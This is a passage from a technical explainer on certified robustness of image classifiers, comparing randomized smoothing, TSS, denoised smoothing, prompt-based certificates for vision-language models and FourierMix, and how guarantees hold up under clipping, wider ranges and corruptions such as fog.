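with constants that depend on the image and the prompts. The label can change only where such a difference is zero, and an exact solution is easy to find. For example, suppose gyoza's lead over samosa is 0.03 cos φ − 0.04 sin φ + 0.01. It falls to zero at about 48 degrees. If the arc runs from 0 to 60 degrees and no other class takes the lead earlier, the gyoza label holds for the first 81% of it.

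In the paper's example, the prediction stays "gyoza" up to 0.77 of the way to the triangular target, then changes to "samosa". With "soft" as the target, the prediction changes to "dumplings" at 0.63, and with "on a plate" it doesn't change at all. The value 0.77 is a position on the arc and doesn't correspond to a fixed change in the food's shape.

The calculation uses no random votes or loose bounds, so it is exact for points on the arc. It also takes little enough computation to repeat for any change that a user can describe. The vision-language model still learned what "triangular" looks like from examples, but these were the captioned images in its original training data.

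### Do real images follow the arc?

A point on the arc may not be the embedding of any possible photograph. For the triangular target, the most similar images in the dataset had a cosine similarity of about 0.92 to the end of the arc, which corresponds to a distance of about 0.4 between vectors of length 1.

Yang and colleagues allow for such mismatches by extending the certificate to every embedding within a distance δ of the arc. The extended certificate holds if the winning class leads each rival by more than δ times the distance between the two class embeddings. The lead can never exceed the distance between those embeddings, so nothing can be certified when δ is 1 or more.

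Yang and colleagues define δ as the largest distance between the embeddings of a matching image and text, so δ is below 1 only if every matching pair has a cosine similarity above 0.5. A pair with a similarity of 0.3 is already 1.18 apart. They leave the choice of δ to the user and don't estimate its real value. They tested the certificate by sampling embeddings within the chosen distance, and the predictions almost always held. The theorem already implies this result, and the test doesn't measure how far the embeddings of real images are from those of their matching texts.

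A more useful experiment compares the arc with sequences of images that show the intended change, some from image generators and others from existing datasets. Yang and colleagues fitted a reference arc to the embeddings of each sequence and measured the share of that arc on which the original label holds. They then compared this share with the one from their certificate. Their baseline was ExactLine, an earlier method that certifies a gradual pixel-by-pixel blend of two images.

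| Change | Images | Blend of two images | Target from prompt | Target from reference image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texture of pets | generated | 18.1 | 7.4 | 6.7 |
| Shape of flowers | generated | 19.3 | 8.7 | 6.6 |
| Colour of food | generated | 9.3 | 9.6 | 6.8 |
| Colour of cars | real | 32.8 | 11.3 | 6.2 |
| Viewpoint of aircraft | real | 31.9 | 26.8 | 27.4 |
| Background of aircraft | real | 13.0 | 14.9 | 11.0 |

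*Average difference from the reference sequence, in percentage points. Lower is better.*

The text-based arc was usually closer to the reference than the blend was, often by a wide margin. It was slightly further from it for the colour of food, the background of aircraft and the style of everyday objects. For the viewpoint of aircraft, the average error was 26.8 points, which would be large enough to make the gyoza's 0.77 almost meaningless.

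The reference sequences also depend partly on the method. For real photographs, Yang and colleagues used CLIP to rank groups of images by their similarity to the prompts, then selected images by hand. This favours sequences that follow the direction of the text. Fitting an arc to each sequence smooths out any detours in the embeddings. Some of the best scores, including many zeros, may come from sequences in which the label never changes, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that these give little information about where a change would occur.

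Another test was whether similarity can measure the strength of a feature at all. New images were ranked along the direction from the average image embedding of one class to that of another. In all four datasets, images from the second class became more common further along the ranking. Because this direction came from images, the result doesn't show that a direction taken from text would work equally well.

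Yang and colleagues recommend using the certificates alongside testing for a specific application, and warn against treating them as guarantees for arbitrary real-world changes or safety-critical use.

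## Why must the transformation be chosen in advance, and at which stage?

TSS requires developers to choose a transformation, such as blur or translation, before they train the network, while the prompt-based method lets a user name a new one after training. Both methods produce a certificate for a stated set of changes, so the certificate itself cannot be the reason TSS requires the choice before training.

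The transformation may have to be chosen at three stages. Every method must specify the set of changes that its certificate covers. The deployed classifier may also apply random changes of a particular type to its input and take a vote over the network's predictions. The network may then need training on such changes, because otherwise its predictions are too inconsistent to certify anything useful. Some methods avoid one or both of the last two requirements.

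### What the statement needs

The transformation φ and its range S must be specified before there is anything to prove. The set of altered images can't contain every possible image, because then only a classifier that always gives the same answer would pass.

The range doesn't have to be chosen in advance, though. In the brightness example, making the copies required choosing the type of change first, but the procedure calculated the range of ±0.51 from the vote count.

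The set also doesn't have to be defined by a named corruption such as fog. An L2 certificate covers every pixel change smaller than its radius, whatever the cause, including thin enough fog. But, as with brightening, fog thin enough to stay within the largest certifiable radius would be invisible.

### Different random changes make different classifiers

The same trained network f gives one smoothed classifier when its predictions are combined by vote over randomly blurred copies of each image, and another when the copies are randomly shifted. These two classifiers can disagree about the same photograph. For example, f might recognise a small bird only by the pattern on its wing. Blurring erases the pattern in most copies, so the blur-smoothed classifier gets the bird wrong, while the shift-smoothed one still gets it right.

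Li and colleagues' blur-smoothed classifier was 59.2% accurate on unchanged ImageNet pictures, and their translation-smoothed classifier was 73.0% accurate. They trained a separate base network for each, which may explain part of the gap.

A certificate for one of these classifiers doesn't apply to the other. Running both side by side doesn't help, because if a blurred picture arrives, only the blur-smoothed classifier has a guarantee, and the system has no way to determine which of the two to use. To get both guarantees, a single classifier has to vote over copies with both kinds of random change. TSS handles blur, translation, brightness and contrast together in this way, but this lowers certified accuracy considerably.

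Korzh and colleagues' General Lipschitz method accepts any resolvable transformation, but its classifier also votes over random changes of the chosen type. GSmooth, by Hao and colleagues, is tied even more closely to the chosen transformation because it includes a surrogate network for one particular corruption.

### Why votes on blurred copies cannot certify rotation

A robustness result for blur, however strong, can't prove anything about rotation. A simple construction (mine, not from the papers) shows this.

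Let x be a photograph of a panda and y the same photograph rotated by 10 degrees. Let B(x) be the set of all Gaussian-blurred copies of x, including x itself, and define B(y) in the same way. For an ordinary photograph, B(x) and B(y) have no image in common, because Gaussian blur is additive and, in exact arithmetic, reversible. If a blurred copy of x equalled a blurred copy of y, removing the smaller amount of blur from both would show that one of the original pictures was a blurred version of the other. That isn't true of a photograph and its rotation unless the picture looks the same from every angle.

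Now compare two base classifiers:

- f₁ labels every image "panda".
- f₂ labels the images in B(y) "monkey" and all others "panda".

Both classifiers label every blurred copy of x "panda". f₁ also labels every blurred copy of y "panda", but f₂ labels them all "monkey". Therefore, only the smoothed version of f₁ is robust to this rotation.

A procedure that uses only the votes on blurred copies of x has the same data in both cases, so it must give the same result. If it certifies the rotation, that certificate is false for f₂, even if the vote is unanimous over infinitely many copies.

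A proof that uses only the votes has to hold for every base classifier that could have produced them, including f₂, even though nobody would train a network like it. A real classifier smoothed over blur may still be quite robust to small rotations.

The construction fails within one family, such as brightness change, because the randomly brightened copies of an image x overlap with those of a slightly brighter x. A base classifier that mislabels many copies of the brighter image must also mislabel some copies of x.

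Gaussian pixel noise is a special case because it can in principle turn any picture into any other. Adding it to x and to a very slightly rotated x gives heavily overlapping distributions of images, so TSS can use this noise to certify rotation in small steps.

The construction does not apply to a deterministic verifier, for a different reason. Such a verifier uses the network's weights, which differ between f₁ and f₂ even where their votes agree.

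### Training decides whether there are enough votes

None of the smoothing theorems requires training on the chosen transformation, but they all require a high vote share. A comparison by Li and colleagues for the combination of blur, translation, brightness and contrast provides the clearest evidence of how training affects the vote share.

On CIFAR-10, the ranges were a squared blur radius of up to 1, shifts of up to 5 pixels, and changes of up to 10% in brightness and in contrast. Under TSS's condition for this combination, the correct label needs about 94% of the votes. On ImageNet, the ranges and the random changes were larger, and the required share is over 99% (my calculations).

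Li and colleagues tested three networks with the same architecture on each dataset. One had ordinary training on clean images. Another was trained with AugMix, a 2020 method that uses mixtures of randomly altered images to improve general robustness. The third had the TSS training, which uses random changes of the same four types. All three got the same smoothing and certification procedure.

| Training of the base classifier | Certified on CIFAR-10 | Certified on ImageNet |
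|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| AugMix | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Matched to the transformation | 58.2% | 32.8% |

The 0.4% for AugMix is two images out of 500. A network must correctly label about 94% of the altered copies of a CIFAR-10 image for that image to be certified, so a network that correctly labelled 90% of the copies of every image would still score zero. General robustness training can therefore make a classifier better in practice and still leave it with almost no certificates.

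However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training on the right transformation. The TSS training also included a little Gaussian pixel noise and consistency regularization, which penalises the network for giving different predictions on different random copies of an image. This penalty encourages the near-unanimous votes required for a certificate. Without separate tests of each ingredient, it is unclear how much of the 58-point gap on CIFAR-10 comes from the choice of transformation.

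The test also covers only one demanding combination. A certificate for brightness alone needs a smaller share of the votes, which an ordinary network might reach on some images.

Matched training can be fairly quick. On ImageNet, Li and colleagues trained existing networks for only two more passes through the data. On CIFAR-10, they trained from scratch for 150 passes.

### How closely must training match the certificate?

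The transformations used in training don't have to match those used in certification exactly. For contrast and brightness on CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues trained with random changes of standard deviation 0.4 but smoothed with 0.6, because wider smoothing helped at large ranges. The model for rotations of up to 30 degrees was trained on angles up to 35 degrees. Its certified accuracy fell from 63.6% at 30 degrees to 48.2% at 50 and 37.4% at 60. A developer can therefore widen the certified range after training, but certified accuracy gradually falls as the range grows.

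Tests with pixel noise suggest that even a different kind of robustness training can help. *Towards Bridging the gap between Empirical and Certified Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (Nandy, Saha and colleagues, 2021) compared CIFAR-10 networks by average certified radius, which counts a mislabelled image as zero. An ordinary network labelled 10.5% of images correctly after smoothing, about as good as guessing among ten classes, and its average radius was 0.035. A network trained on Gaussian noise had an average radius of 0.494.

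A third network had adversarial training, in which an attack makes small pixel changes to the training images to cause mistakes. It had never trained on Gaussian noise, yet its average radius was 0.367, ten times that of the ordinary network.

Nandy and colleagues then raised this to 1.102 without any further training. Their method has two steps:

1. Auto-Noise chooses a suitable noise level for each test image.
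2. Adaptation adds noise of that level to a set of clean images and uses them to update the averages with which the network rescales its internal values.

With the same two steps, the ordinary network reached only 0.154, so the earlier training still mattered a great deal.

The figure of 1.102 needs some caution because the standard theorem assumes one fixed noise level. If Auto-Noise chooses a different noise level for an altered image than for the original, the altered image goes to a different smoothed classifier, and the theorem doesn't cover that case.

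### Methods that accept the transformation later

Deterministic verifiers are the clearest example of methods that let the user choose the transformation after training. A tool such as DeepG takes a trained network and a range of rotation angles, and the user can later check the same network for scaling. On TinyImageNet, Super-DeepG's result for a network with no geometric training was about as good as the earlier result for a network trained specifically for such proofs.

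Training still matters for these tools because it affects how easily they can certify a network. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) considers small changes to every pixel. Adversarially trained networks resist attacks well in this setting, but verifiers can't certify them in a reasonable time, because the time for an exact proof can grow exponentially with network size.

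Developers can avoid this problem by training on the verifier's bounds, though this somewhat lowers ordinary accuracy. De Palma reduces this drop in accuracy by training the new network to match the internal features of an adversarially trained one. Both methods require a stated set of pixel changes during training.

The perturbations used in training need not include the transformation to be certified later. In experiments by Balunović and colleagues, training with adversarial pixel noise made shifted digits much easier to certify, and it could help with other transformations too.

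TSS for rotation is an intermediate case. The deployed classifier uses only pixel noise, so the angles are specified at certification. In principle, one could later certify the same classifier for scaling without changing how it makes predictions.

In practice, rotation was introduced much earlier, during training. For ImageNet, Li and colleagues took a network that was already robust to Gaussian noise and trained it further on images with random rotations of up to 35 degrees, pixel noise and brightness shifts. All of their rotation models had trained on rotated images, so the results don't show how much certified accuracy would remain without this training. It would probably be lower, since the correct label has to receive a large share of the votes at every angle. But that depends on recognising rotated images, which a network could learn to do from any sufficiently varied training data.

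Of the methods discussed here, the prompt-based certificates of Yang and colleagues for vision-language models allow the transformation to be chosen latest. Yang and colleagues suggest using the certificates to monitor a deployed model, where someone could write the two prompts that specify the transformation after noticing a new kind of variation. The tradeoff is that the certificate covers a path of embeddings rather than a set of actual images.

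### Putting a denoiser in front of an ordinary classifier

Smoothing with pixel noise used to require training the classifier on noisy images. *Denoised Smoothing* (Salman and colleagues, 2020) removed this requirement by placing a denoising network in front of an ordinary classifier. The system still adds random noise to the image, but the denoiser tries to remove it before the classifier labels the result. The certificate remains valid because the denoiser and the classifier together count as a single base classifier.

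The early denoisers were custom-made and not very good. Certified accuracy on ImageNet with them was 33% at an L2 radius of 0.5, compared with 57% for the best networks trained specifically for smoothing. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) replaced the denoiser with a publicly available diffusion model. Diffusion models generate images by starting from pure noise and gradually removing it, so they have already learned to remove Gaussian noise of many strengths.

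The only technical difficulty is to match the two kinds of noise. Smoothing adds noise of standard deviation σ to the image. A diffusion model expects a mixture

√α × image + √(1 − α) × standard Gaussian noise,

where α gets smaller as the noise gets stronger. Multiplying the noisy image by √α gives exactly this mixture if α = 1/(1 + σ²). With σ = 0.5 on the model's own pixel scale, for instance, α is 0.8. The system looks up the corresponding step of the diffusion model, runs it once and passes the result to the classifier.

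Image generation repeats denoising steps hundreds of times, but here a single step works better. Carlini and colleagues think this is because the first step already uses all the information in the noisy picture. Further steps add noise and fill in details that may be wrong. A single step also saves a lot of computation, since every image needs thousands of votes.

Carlini and colleagues raised certified accuracy on ImageNet to 71.1% at a radius of 0.5 without training any models themselves. The advantage disappears at large radii. At a radius of 3, their method certified 13.1%, compared with 23.4% for the best specially trained network. Some of the gain at small radii may come from larger models and extra training data, which most of the older methods did not have.

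*Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) points out that this approach still depends on training a denoiser. It works "without any training" only because somebody else has already trained one. The denoiser must be trained for a known type of noise, so the requirement to know the noise in advance has moved from the classifier to the denoiser.

Training the classifier further on denoised images also helps, because they differ from real ones. This raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 63.0% to 65.5% at a radius of 0.5. A denoiser sometimes hallucinates, producing something that wasn't in the original image. *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness* (2024) refines the training by using the classifier's confidence to detect such images and leave them out.

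### Would denoising work for semantic transformations?

Carlini and colleagues certify robustness only to L2 changes. No one seems to have published work combining their method with certificates for rotation or blur, although such work may exist.

For rotation, combining TSS with a denoised classifier looks straightforward, because TSS needs an L2 certificate at each sampled angle and a denoised classifier can supply one. If this worked, an ordinary classifier could get a rotation certificate without being trained on noise or rotation for that purpose. Certified accuracy might also rise, since pixel noise is probably the reason the ImageNet results for rotation are so low.

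But the denoiser would have to clean up tilted pictures with black corners, which are rare in its training data. The computation would also be heavy, because the 552-million-parameter diffusion model would have to run for every vote in a procedure that is already slow.

A Gaussian denoiser wouldn't help with blur, because the smoothed classifier votes over randomly blurred copies of the image rather than noisy ones. Developers would instead need a network trained on blurred pictures to remove random blur. They could then use an ordinary classifier, but they would still have to choose blur before building the system.

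Certification therefore logically requires the set to be specified first, and no future method can remove that requirement. In practice, most methods, including those with the best certified accuracy on full-size ImageNet images, also require the type of change to be known earlier, during training or when building the classifier. The table shows what information each method requires and when. Its training column describes how researchers have trained networks for these methods, but the proofs would also hold for networks trained differently.

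| Method | During training | In the deployed classifier | At certification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing with pixel noise | Gaussian noise | Gaussian noise | Nothing more, since the votes give an L2 radius |
| Diffusion denoising | Gaussian noise, for the denoiser only | Gaussian noise and the denoiser | Nothing more, since the votes give an L2 radius |
| TSS and General Lipschitz, for brightness, blur or translation | Usually the same type of change | Random changes of that type | Range |
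| TSS, for rotation or scaling | The same type of change and Gaussian noise | Gaussian noise | Type and range |
| GSmooth | Examples of the corruption, for the surrogate | The surrogate and random severities | Range of severities |
| Checking every whole-pixel shift | Nothing specific | Nothing | Range |
| DeepG, Super-DeepG and Semantify-NN | Nothing specific, though tolerance of small pixel changes helps | Nothing | Type and range |
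| Certified training for geometric changes | Type and range | Nothing | Type and range |
| ApproxLine and GCERT | Examples of the change, for the generator | Nothing | A line between two latent codes |
| Prompts for vision-language models | Nothing specific | Nothing | Two prompts |

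## What happens when the real corruption differs from the certified one?

Suppose a classifier has a certificate for brightness changes of up to 40%, and a camera overexposes a photograph by 30%. The certificate may still not apply, because an image file cannot store a value brighter than white.

### Clipped pixels and lost edges

The brightness certificate by Li and colleagues covers the shifted image x + b with no pixel values clipped. In an image file, a pixel at 0.9 brightened by 0.3 stops at the maximum of 1.0. If the classifier then draws a random shift of −0.3, the pixel ends up at 0.7 instead of the 0.9 that the proof assumes.

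An additive change has to be reversible, because a shift of 0.3 followed by one of −0.3 must equal no shift. Clipping is irreversible because pixels at 0.8 and 0.9 both become 1.0 after a shift of 0.3, and no later shift can separate them. The classifier then votes on images that no single shift of the original could produce, so the theorem doesn't cover them.

Clipping can change a picture a lot. If it removes 0.2 from a tenth of the pixel values, the clipped picture is 3.5 away from the unclipped one in L2 distance on CIFAR-10, and about 25 away on ImageNet. The certificate still holds for shifts that push no pixel past black or white. For a picture with values between 0.1 and 0.8, these are the shifts from −0.1 to 0.2. The whole ±0.4 range avoids clipping only if every value lies between 0.4 and 0.6, which rules out nearly all photographs. A network may well classify clipped pictures correctly,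 but the attacks in the TSS paper also left out clipping, so they don't test this.

Translation has a similar problem. Li and colleagues fill the empty border with a mirror image and treat shifts as additive, which implies that shifting a picture right and then back left restores it. But shifting a row of pixels with values 1, 2, 3, 4 one place to the right with a mirrored border gives 1, 1, 2, 3, and shifting it back gives 1, 2, 3, 3, because the 4 was lost at the edge. The additive argument holds exactly if pixels that leave on one side re-enter on the other. Unless the software wraps pictures around in this way, the 50.0% certified accuracy for translation on ImageNet rests on an approximation.

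Checking every whole-pixel shift avoids this difficulty and works for any fixed rule for filling the border, including filling it with black. But no such rule reproduces the effect of moving a camera, which brings new scenery into view. At a shift of 100 pixels, the filled strip takes up 45% of an ImageNet picture's width.

The black corners in the rotation certificate are less of a concern, because the classifier ignores whatever a tilted camera records there. The images still differ inside the central circle, because a tilted camera takes a new picture of the scene, while the certificate covers pictures that software interpolated from the upright one.

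### Allowing for a small pixel difference

Some TSS certificates allow for such discrepancies by covering any additional pixel change with an L2 length of up to 0.05. The table shows how much worse the results are with this allowance.

| Change | Collection | Pixel noise σ | Certified without the allowance | Certified with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation ±10°, brightness ±10% | CIFAR-10 | 0.05 | 70.2% | 64.2% |
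| Scaling ±30%, brightness ±30% | CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 54.2% | 51.2% |
| Rotation ±50°, brightness ±20% | MNIST | 0.12 | 97.0% | 96.6% |
| Scaling ±30%, brightness ±30% | ImageNet | 0.5 | 23.4% | 22.6% |

The loss is largest when the noise is weakest. The certified radius is σΦ⁻¹(pA), so an extra 0.05 in the required radius equals one standard deviation of the noise when σ is 0.05, but only a tenth of one when σ is 0.5. An image that previously needed 84% of the votes at every angle would now need about 98% when σ is 0.05 and 86% when σ is 0.5.

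The allowance is useful against an attacker. On CIFAR-10, adding a pixel change of this length to the rotation and brightness attack cut the undefended network's accuracy from 56.8% to 29.6%. But the allowance is tiny compared with the differences to expect between a corruption computed by a formula and one captured by a camera. Changing every pixel value by one level out of 255 has an L2 length of about 0.22 on CIFAR-10 and 1.5 on ImageNet. Even saving a rotated picture as an ordinary image file typically exceeds the allowance of 0.05, because rounding pixel values to the nearest level produces a total change of about 0.06 on CIFAR-10 and 0.4 on ImageNet.

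A larger allowance would soon reach the method's limit. The certified radius of the CIFAR-10 rotation model can't exceed about 3σ, or 0.15. That is too small to cover an irregular change of one intensity level at every pixel, even if none of the radius were needed to cover the gaps between sampled angles.

### Going past the intended range

The real corruption can also be of the certified type but stronger than the certified range allows. Li and colleagues tried to certify the same images over wider ranges, using the models they had built for the ranges in their main results.

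| Change on ImageNet | Original range | Certified | Wider range | Certified | Under attack, original range | Under attack, wider range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | ±40% | 70.0% | ±50% | 69.6% | 70.4% | 70.0% |
| Gaussian blur | squared radius 36 | 51.6% | 44 | 48.8% | 52.6% | 49.8% |
| Translation | 100 pixels | 50.0% | 110 pixels | 46.8% | 69.2% | 69.0% |
| Contrast, with brightness ±40% | ±40% | 61.4% | ±50% | 45.0% | 68.4% | 67.6% |
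| Rotation, with brightness ±20% | ±30° | 26.8% | ±45° | 21.8% | 36.8% | 33.4% |
| Scaling, with brightness ±30% | ±30% | 23.4% | ±50% | 11.6% | 36.0% | 26.6% |

(The paper's main text gives the certified accuracy for brightness as falling from 70.4% to 70.0%. According to the detailed results, those are the accuracies under attack.)

Li and colleagues conclude that there is "no significant or immediate degradation" beyond the original range. That fits the results for brightness and blur, but certified accuracy fell by 16 points for contrast and by half for scaling. For contrast, accuracy under attack hardly changed, so the decline was only in how much robustness could be proved. For scaling, the classifier itself got worse.

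Certified accuracy under translation looks stable only because the test stopped at 110 pixels, below this model's sampling limit of 114. It would drop from 46.8% at 110 pixels to zero at 115, even though the classifier itself would not suddenly get worse.

### Fog, snow and other corruptions outside the family

Researchers commonly use CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C, which Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich introduced, to test whether protection against some corruptions carries over to others. These benchmarks contain copies of the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test images altered with 15 main types of corruption, at five levels of severity. The main types cover noise, blur, weather and digital effects such as JPEG compression. Four extra types are available.

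Li and colleagues tested the TSS models for blur, translation, brightness and contrast on all 19 corruption types at the highest severity, using 500 images for each. They compared these models with ordinary networks and with AugMix, which they describe as the state of the art on these benchmarks at the time.

TSS's training included four of the 19 corruption types (Gaussian blur, brightness, contrast and a little Gaussian noise), so the averages without those four are a better test of transfer.

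| Test images | Ordinary network | AugMix | TSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C, all 19 types | 53.9% | 65.5% | 67.4% |
| CIFAR-10-C, the 15 types new to TSS | 56.6% | 67.4% | 68.1% |
| ImageNet-C, all 19 types | 18.3% | 25.7% | 21.9% |
| ImageNet-C, the 15 types new to TSS | 18.0% | 26.3% | 22.0% |

*Empirical accuracy. The rows for 15 types are averages calculated from the published results for each type. The paper's main table gives 65.6% for AugMix on CIFAR-10-C, but the individual results average 65.5%.*

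On CIFAR-10-C, the TSS model's lead over AugMix shrinks from two points to less than one. On ImageNet-C, more than half of the TSS model's gain over the ordinary network on new corruption types comes from pixelation. TSS labelled 55.6% of the pixelated images correctly, compared with 19.6% for the ordinary network.

The improvement depends on how closely the new corruption resembles the ones used in training. On CIFAR-10-C, TSS raised accuracy from 49.0% to 75.6% for defocus blur, from 46.6% to 72.2% for frosted-glass blur and from 42.0% to 76.0% for pixelation. All three remove fine detail, as Gaussian blur does, so a network trained on blurred pictures has probably learned to classify images without it.

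Under fog, accuracy was slightly lower than the ordinary network's on CIFAR-10-C (62.0% against 63.4%) and clearly lower on ImageNet-C (18.0% against 24.0%). The gap was larger under strong colour saturation, with 63.6% against 79.6% on CIFAR-10-C.

Li and colleagues also report that training with Gaussian noise, as TSS does, gave much higher accuracy on impulse noise and shot noise than ordinary training or AugMix. Their detailed results support this for ordinary training but not for AugMix. On CIFAR-10-C, AugMix was better than TSS by 4.8 points on impulse noise and 0.8 on shot noise. On ImageNet-C, TSS was better, but only by 2.2 and 1.0 points.

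The most surprising result is for brightness, which TSS had trained on and certified. TSS classified 71.8% of the brightened CIFAR-10-C images correctly, compared with 82.4% for the ordinary network. A model built to withstand four changes at once has probably lost some accuracy on images that an ordinary network classifies easily. Li and colleagues suggest that the images were too badly altered for even people to recognise, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the ordinary network still recognised more than four out of five.

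Hao and colleagues found much the same with GSmooth on six CIFAR-10-C corruptions that involve no randomness. GSmooth scored 0.2 to 1.9 points higher than TSS on each, but AugMix was again far better on brightness, with 82.4% against GSmooth's 72.1%. The test provides little evidence about transfer, because GSmooth can be built to certify five of the six corruptions. Only motion blur is missing from its certified results, and on that corruption GSmooth reached 70.5%, compared with 70.2% for TSS and 68.6% for AugMix.

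These accuracies were measured on one altered copy of each test image, so they are not certified, and a slightly different pattern of snow or fog could lower them. The TSS model's results on fog neither extend nor weaken its certificates for the four named changes.

### Computing a certificate on a corrupted picture

Sun and colleagues studied a different kind of guarantee, the L2 certificate. A deployed smoothed classifier can compute one for any picture it receives, including a foggy one, so they measured how large the certified radius is on corrupted pictures. The figures below come from their 2021 preprint of the work, which later appeared at ECCV 2022, a computer vision conference.

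The evaluation used the smoothing procedure of Cohen and colleagues, with 100,000 noisy copies per image, and measured the average certified radius. On CIFAR-10, the noise had σ = 0.25, so no certified radius could exceed about 0.95.

The networks were trained by three methods. One only adds Gaussian noise to the training images. The other two build on this to enlarge the certified radius. SmoothAdv adds adversarial training, and MACER makes a larger radius one of the training goals.

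How far the average radius fell depended strongly on the type of corruption. Noise, pixelation and JPEG compression lowered it only slightly. For brightness, fog, frost, snow and contrast as a group, it fell by up to 54% at the highest severity according to the paper's text, or 56% according to a figure caption. SmoothAdv and MACER gave larger radii on clean images but showed the same sharp decline. On ImageNet, the network trained with Gaussian noise had an average radius of 0.600 on clean images and 0.256 across the corruptions in ImageNet-C, a drop of 57%.

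Sun and colleagues explain this with spatial frequency, which is how rapidly brightness varies across a picture. Fog varies slowly, so it has a low frequency. Random pixel noise also contains high frequencies, because its brightness can change from one pixel to the next.

To test the explanation without relying on a particular benchmark, they added wave patterns to CIFAR-10 images, one frequency at a time and always with the same L2 norm. The average radius stayed high for fine waves but was below 0.3 for coarse and medium waves with all three training methods.

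The likely reason is that the Gaussian noise used in training mainly disturbs a photograph's fine detail. The noise is equally strong at all frequencies, while most of the variation in a photograph is at low frequencies. A network trained on this noise therefore learns to rely on the broad pattern of light and dark, which fog changes.

Frequency may not be the whole explanation. The network trained with Gaussian noise lost 59% of its average radius under fog and 70% under contrast changes, but only 15% under snow and 5% under brightness changes, even though all four corruptions are in the low-frequency group.

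Fog and low contrast also both make light and dark areas more alike. A corruption that reduces all pixel differences to 40% of their original size reduces the distance between any two pictures by the same proportion. The largest possible certified radius would then shrink, even for a classifier that recognised the flattened pictures perfectly.

Sun and colleagues argue that the corruptions are not simply too difficult, because networks designed for empirical robustness remain accurate on them. But a certified radius, unlike accuracy, depends on these distances. The wave experiment is better evidence for their explanation, since adding the same pattern to two pictures doesn't change the distance between them.

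### FourierMix

Their remedy, FourierMix, adds training images with changes at every frequency. It uses the Fourier transform, which rewrites a picture as a sum of waves, each with an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (which determines where its peaks lie). FourierMix creates a new training image in the following steps.

1. Multiply the amplitude of each wave by a random factor close to 1. On CIFAR-10, the factor can vary by up to 20% to 60%, depending on the chosen severity.
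2. Shift the phase of each wave by a small random amount, at most 15 to 45 degrees on CIFAR-10. This limit is important because the phases contain most of the information about what a picture shows.
3. Turn the waves back into a picture and blend it with a randomly transformed copy of the original, such as a rotated one.
4. Repeat the process to make three such blends, mix them with random weights, and blend the result with the original image.

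The random changes are proportional to a wave's strength, so a strong wave and a weak one change by similar percentages. Pixel noise adds equal amounts to both, which changes the weak one by a much larger percentage.

Sun and colleagues also penalise the network for inconsistent predictions at two levels, across noisy copies of the same picture and between the original and its FourierMix versions. A simpler baseline penalises inconsistency only across noisy copies and does not use FourierMix.

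| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean | Snow | Frost | Fog | Brightness | Contrast | CIFAR-10-C average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.461 | 0.394 | 0.347 | 0.187 | 0.439 | 0.137 | 0.363 |
| Gaussian noise and consistency | 0.535 | 0.449 | 0.378 | 0.235 | 0.485 | 0.185 | 0.439 |
| FourierMix with two-level consistency | 0.535 | 0.477 | 0.432 | 0.275 | 0.517 | 0.220 | 0.460 |

*Average certified radius.*

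The full method improves the CIFAR-10-C average by about 27% over training with Gaussian noise alone. Consistency accounts for 0.076 of the total increase of 0.097. FourierMix helps more on the corruptions it was designed for, and contributes almost half of the gain under fog. Even so, the average radius is 49% below the clean value under fog and 59% below it under contrast changes.

On ImageNet-C, the full method scored 0.397, the simpler consistency baseline 0.395, and FourierMix with a one-level penalty 0.399. Nearly all of the improvement over Gaussian noise training therefore came from consistency.

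The study also shows that a gain on one set of corruptions may not carry over to another. AutoAugment, which searches for a good set of training alterations, raised the average radius from 0.363 to 0.372 on CIFAR-10-C but lowered it from 0.314 to 0.304 on CIFAR-10-C̄, a second benchmark with different corruptions. Sun and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the large overlap between AutoAugment's alterations and the corruptions in CIFAR-10-C.

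Sun and colleagues therefore built a further benchmark, CIFAR-10-F, with 192 test sets that concentrate noise around different frequencies. When both methods were trained with the two-level consistency penalty, FourierMix beat AugMix by 11.8% on average. The benchmark may favour FourierMix because both alter images through their frequencies, although Sun and colleagues point out that the two do so in different ways.

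### A radius around a foggy picture

Suppose a smoothed classifier receives a foggy photograph of a panda, returns "panda" and certifies a radius of 0.3. The certificate proves that pixel changes within that radius of the foggy picture will not alter the answer, but it does not prove that adding fog to the clear photograph leaves its label unchanged.

The two pictures are too far apart for one certificate to cover both. On CIFAR-10, haze that raised every pixel value by 0.1 would move the picture by 5.5 in L2 distance. The largest possible radius in this study is 0.95, so the certified regions around the two pictures would not even meet.

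The certificate doesn't show that the label is correct, either. Researchers can count wrong labels as zero in the average certified radius only because they know the correct ones, which a camera system on the road doesn't.

One could prove robustness to fog itself by certifying the picture at many densities between clear and foggy, then bounding the pixel difference between neighbouring densities, as TSS does with rotation angles. This would make fog another named family, but it would require a program that draws the fog, and the proof would cover only the patterns that the program can draw at densities in the chosen range.

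Sun and colleagues experimented only with L2 certificates. They suggest extending the analysis to certificates for semantic transformations, which would show, for example, how much of a rotation guarantee remains on foggy pictures.

### Transfer depends on more than the training corruption

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) shows that the choice of network also affects how well robustness transfers. The study adapted 40 networks, pretrained on large image collections, to six classification tasks. All the adapted models trained against the same kind of attack, which may change each pixel value by up to 4 levels out of 255.

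The tests then included attacks with different limits on pixel changes and eleven common corruptions, such as snow, blur and JPEG compression. With two training objectives and three ways of adapting each network, this came to 1,440 combinations and 7,200 measurements.

Accuracy varied considerably between combinations, even though all had trained against the same attack. Convolutional networks, an older design that applies small filters across the image, often did best when they had first been trained on a large collection of labelled images. When little computing time was available for the adaptation, starting from networks that had already trained against attacks worked better. Two models protected against the same perturbation can therefore differ considerably in their robustness to snow.

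Software generates all of these corruptions, including the snow. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* cites earlier research which found that robustness to artificial corruptions is only weakly related to robustness to natural changes in images, at least for networks trained from scratch. Later work found a stronger relationship when the tests covered a wide range of artificial corruptions.

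## Can a guarantee cover corruptions that nobody has listed?

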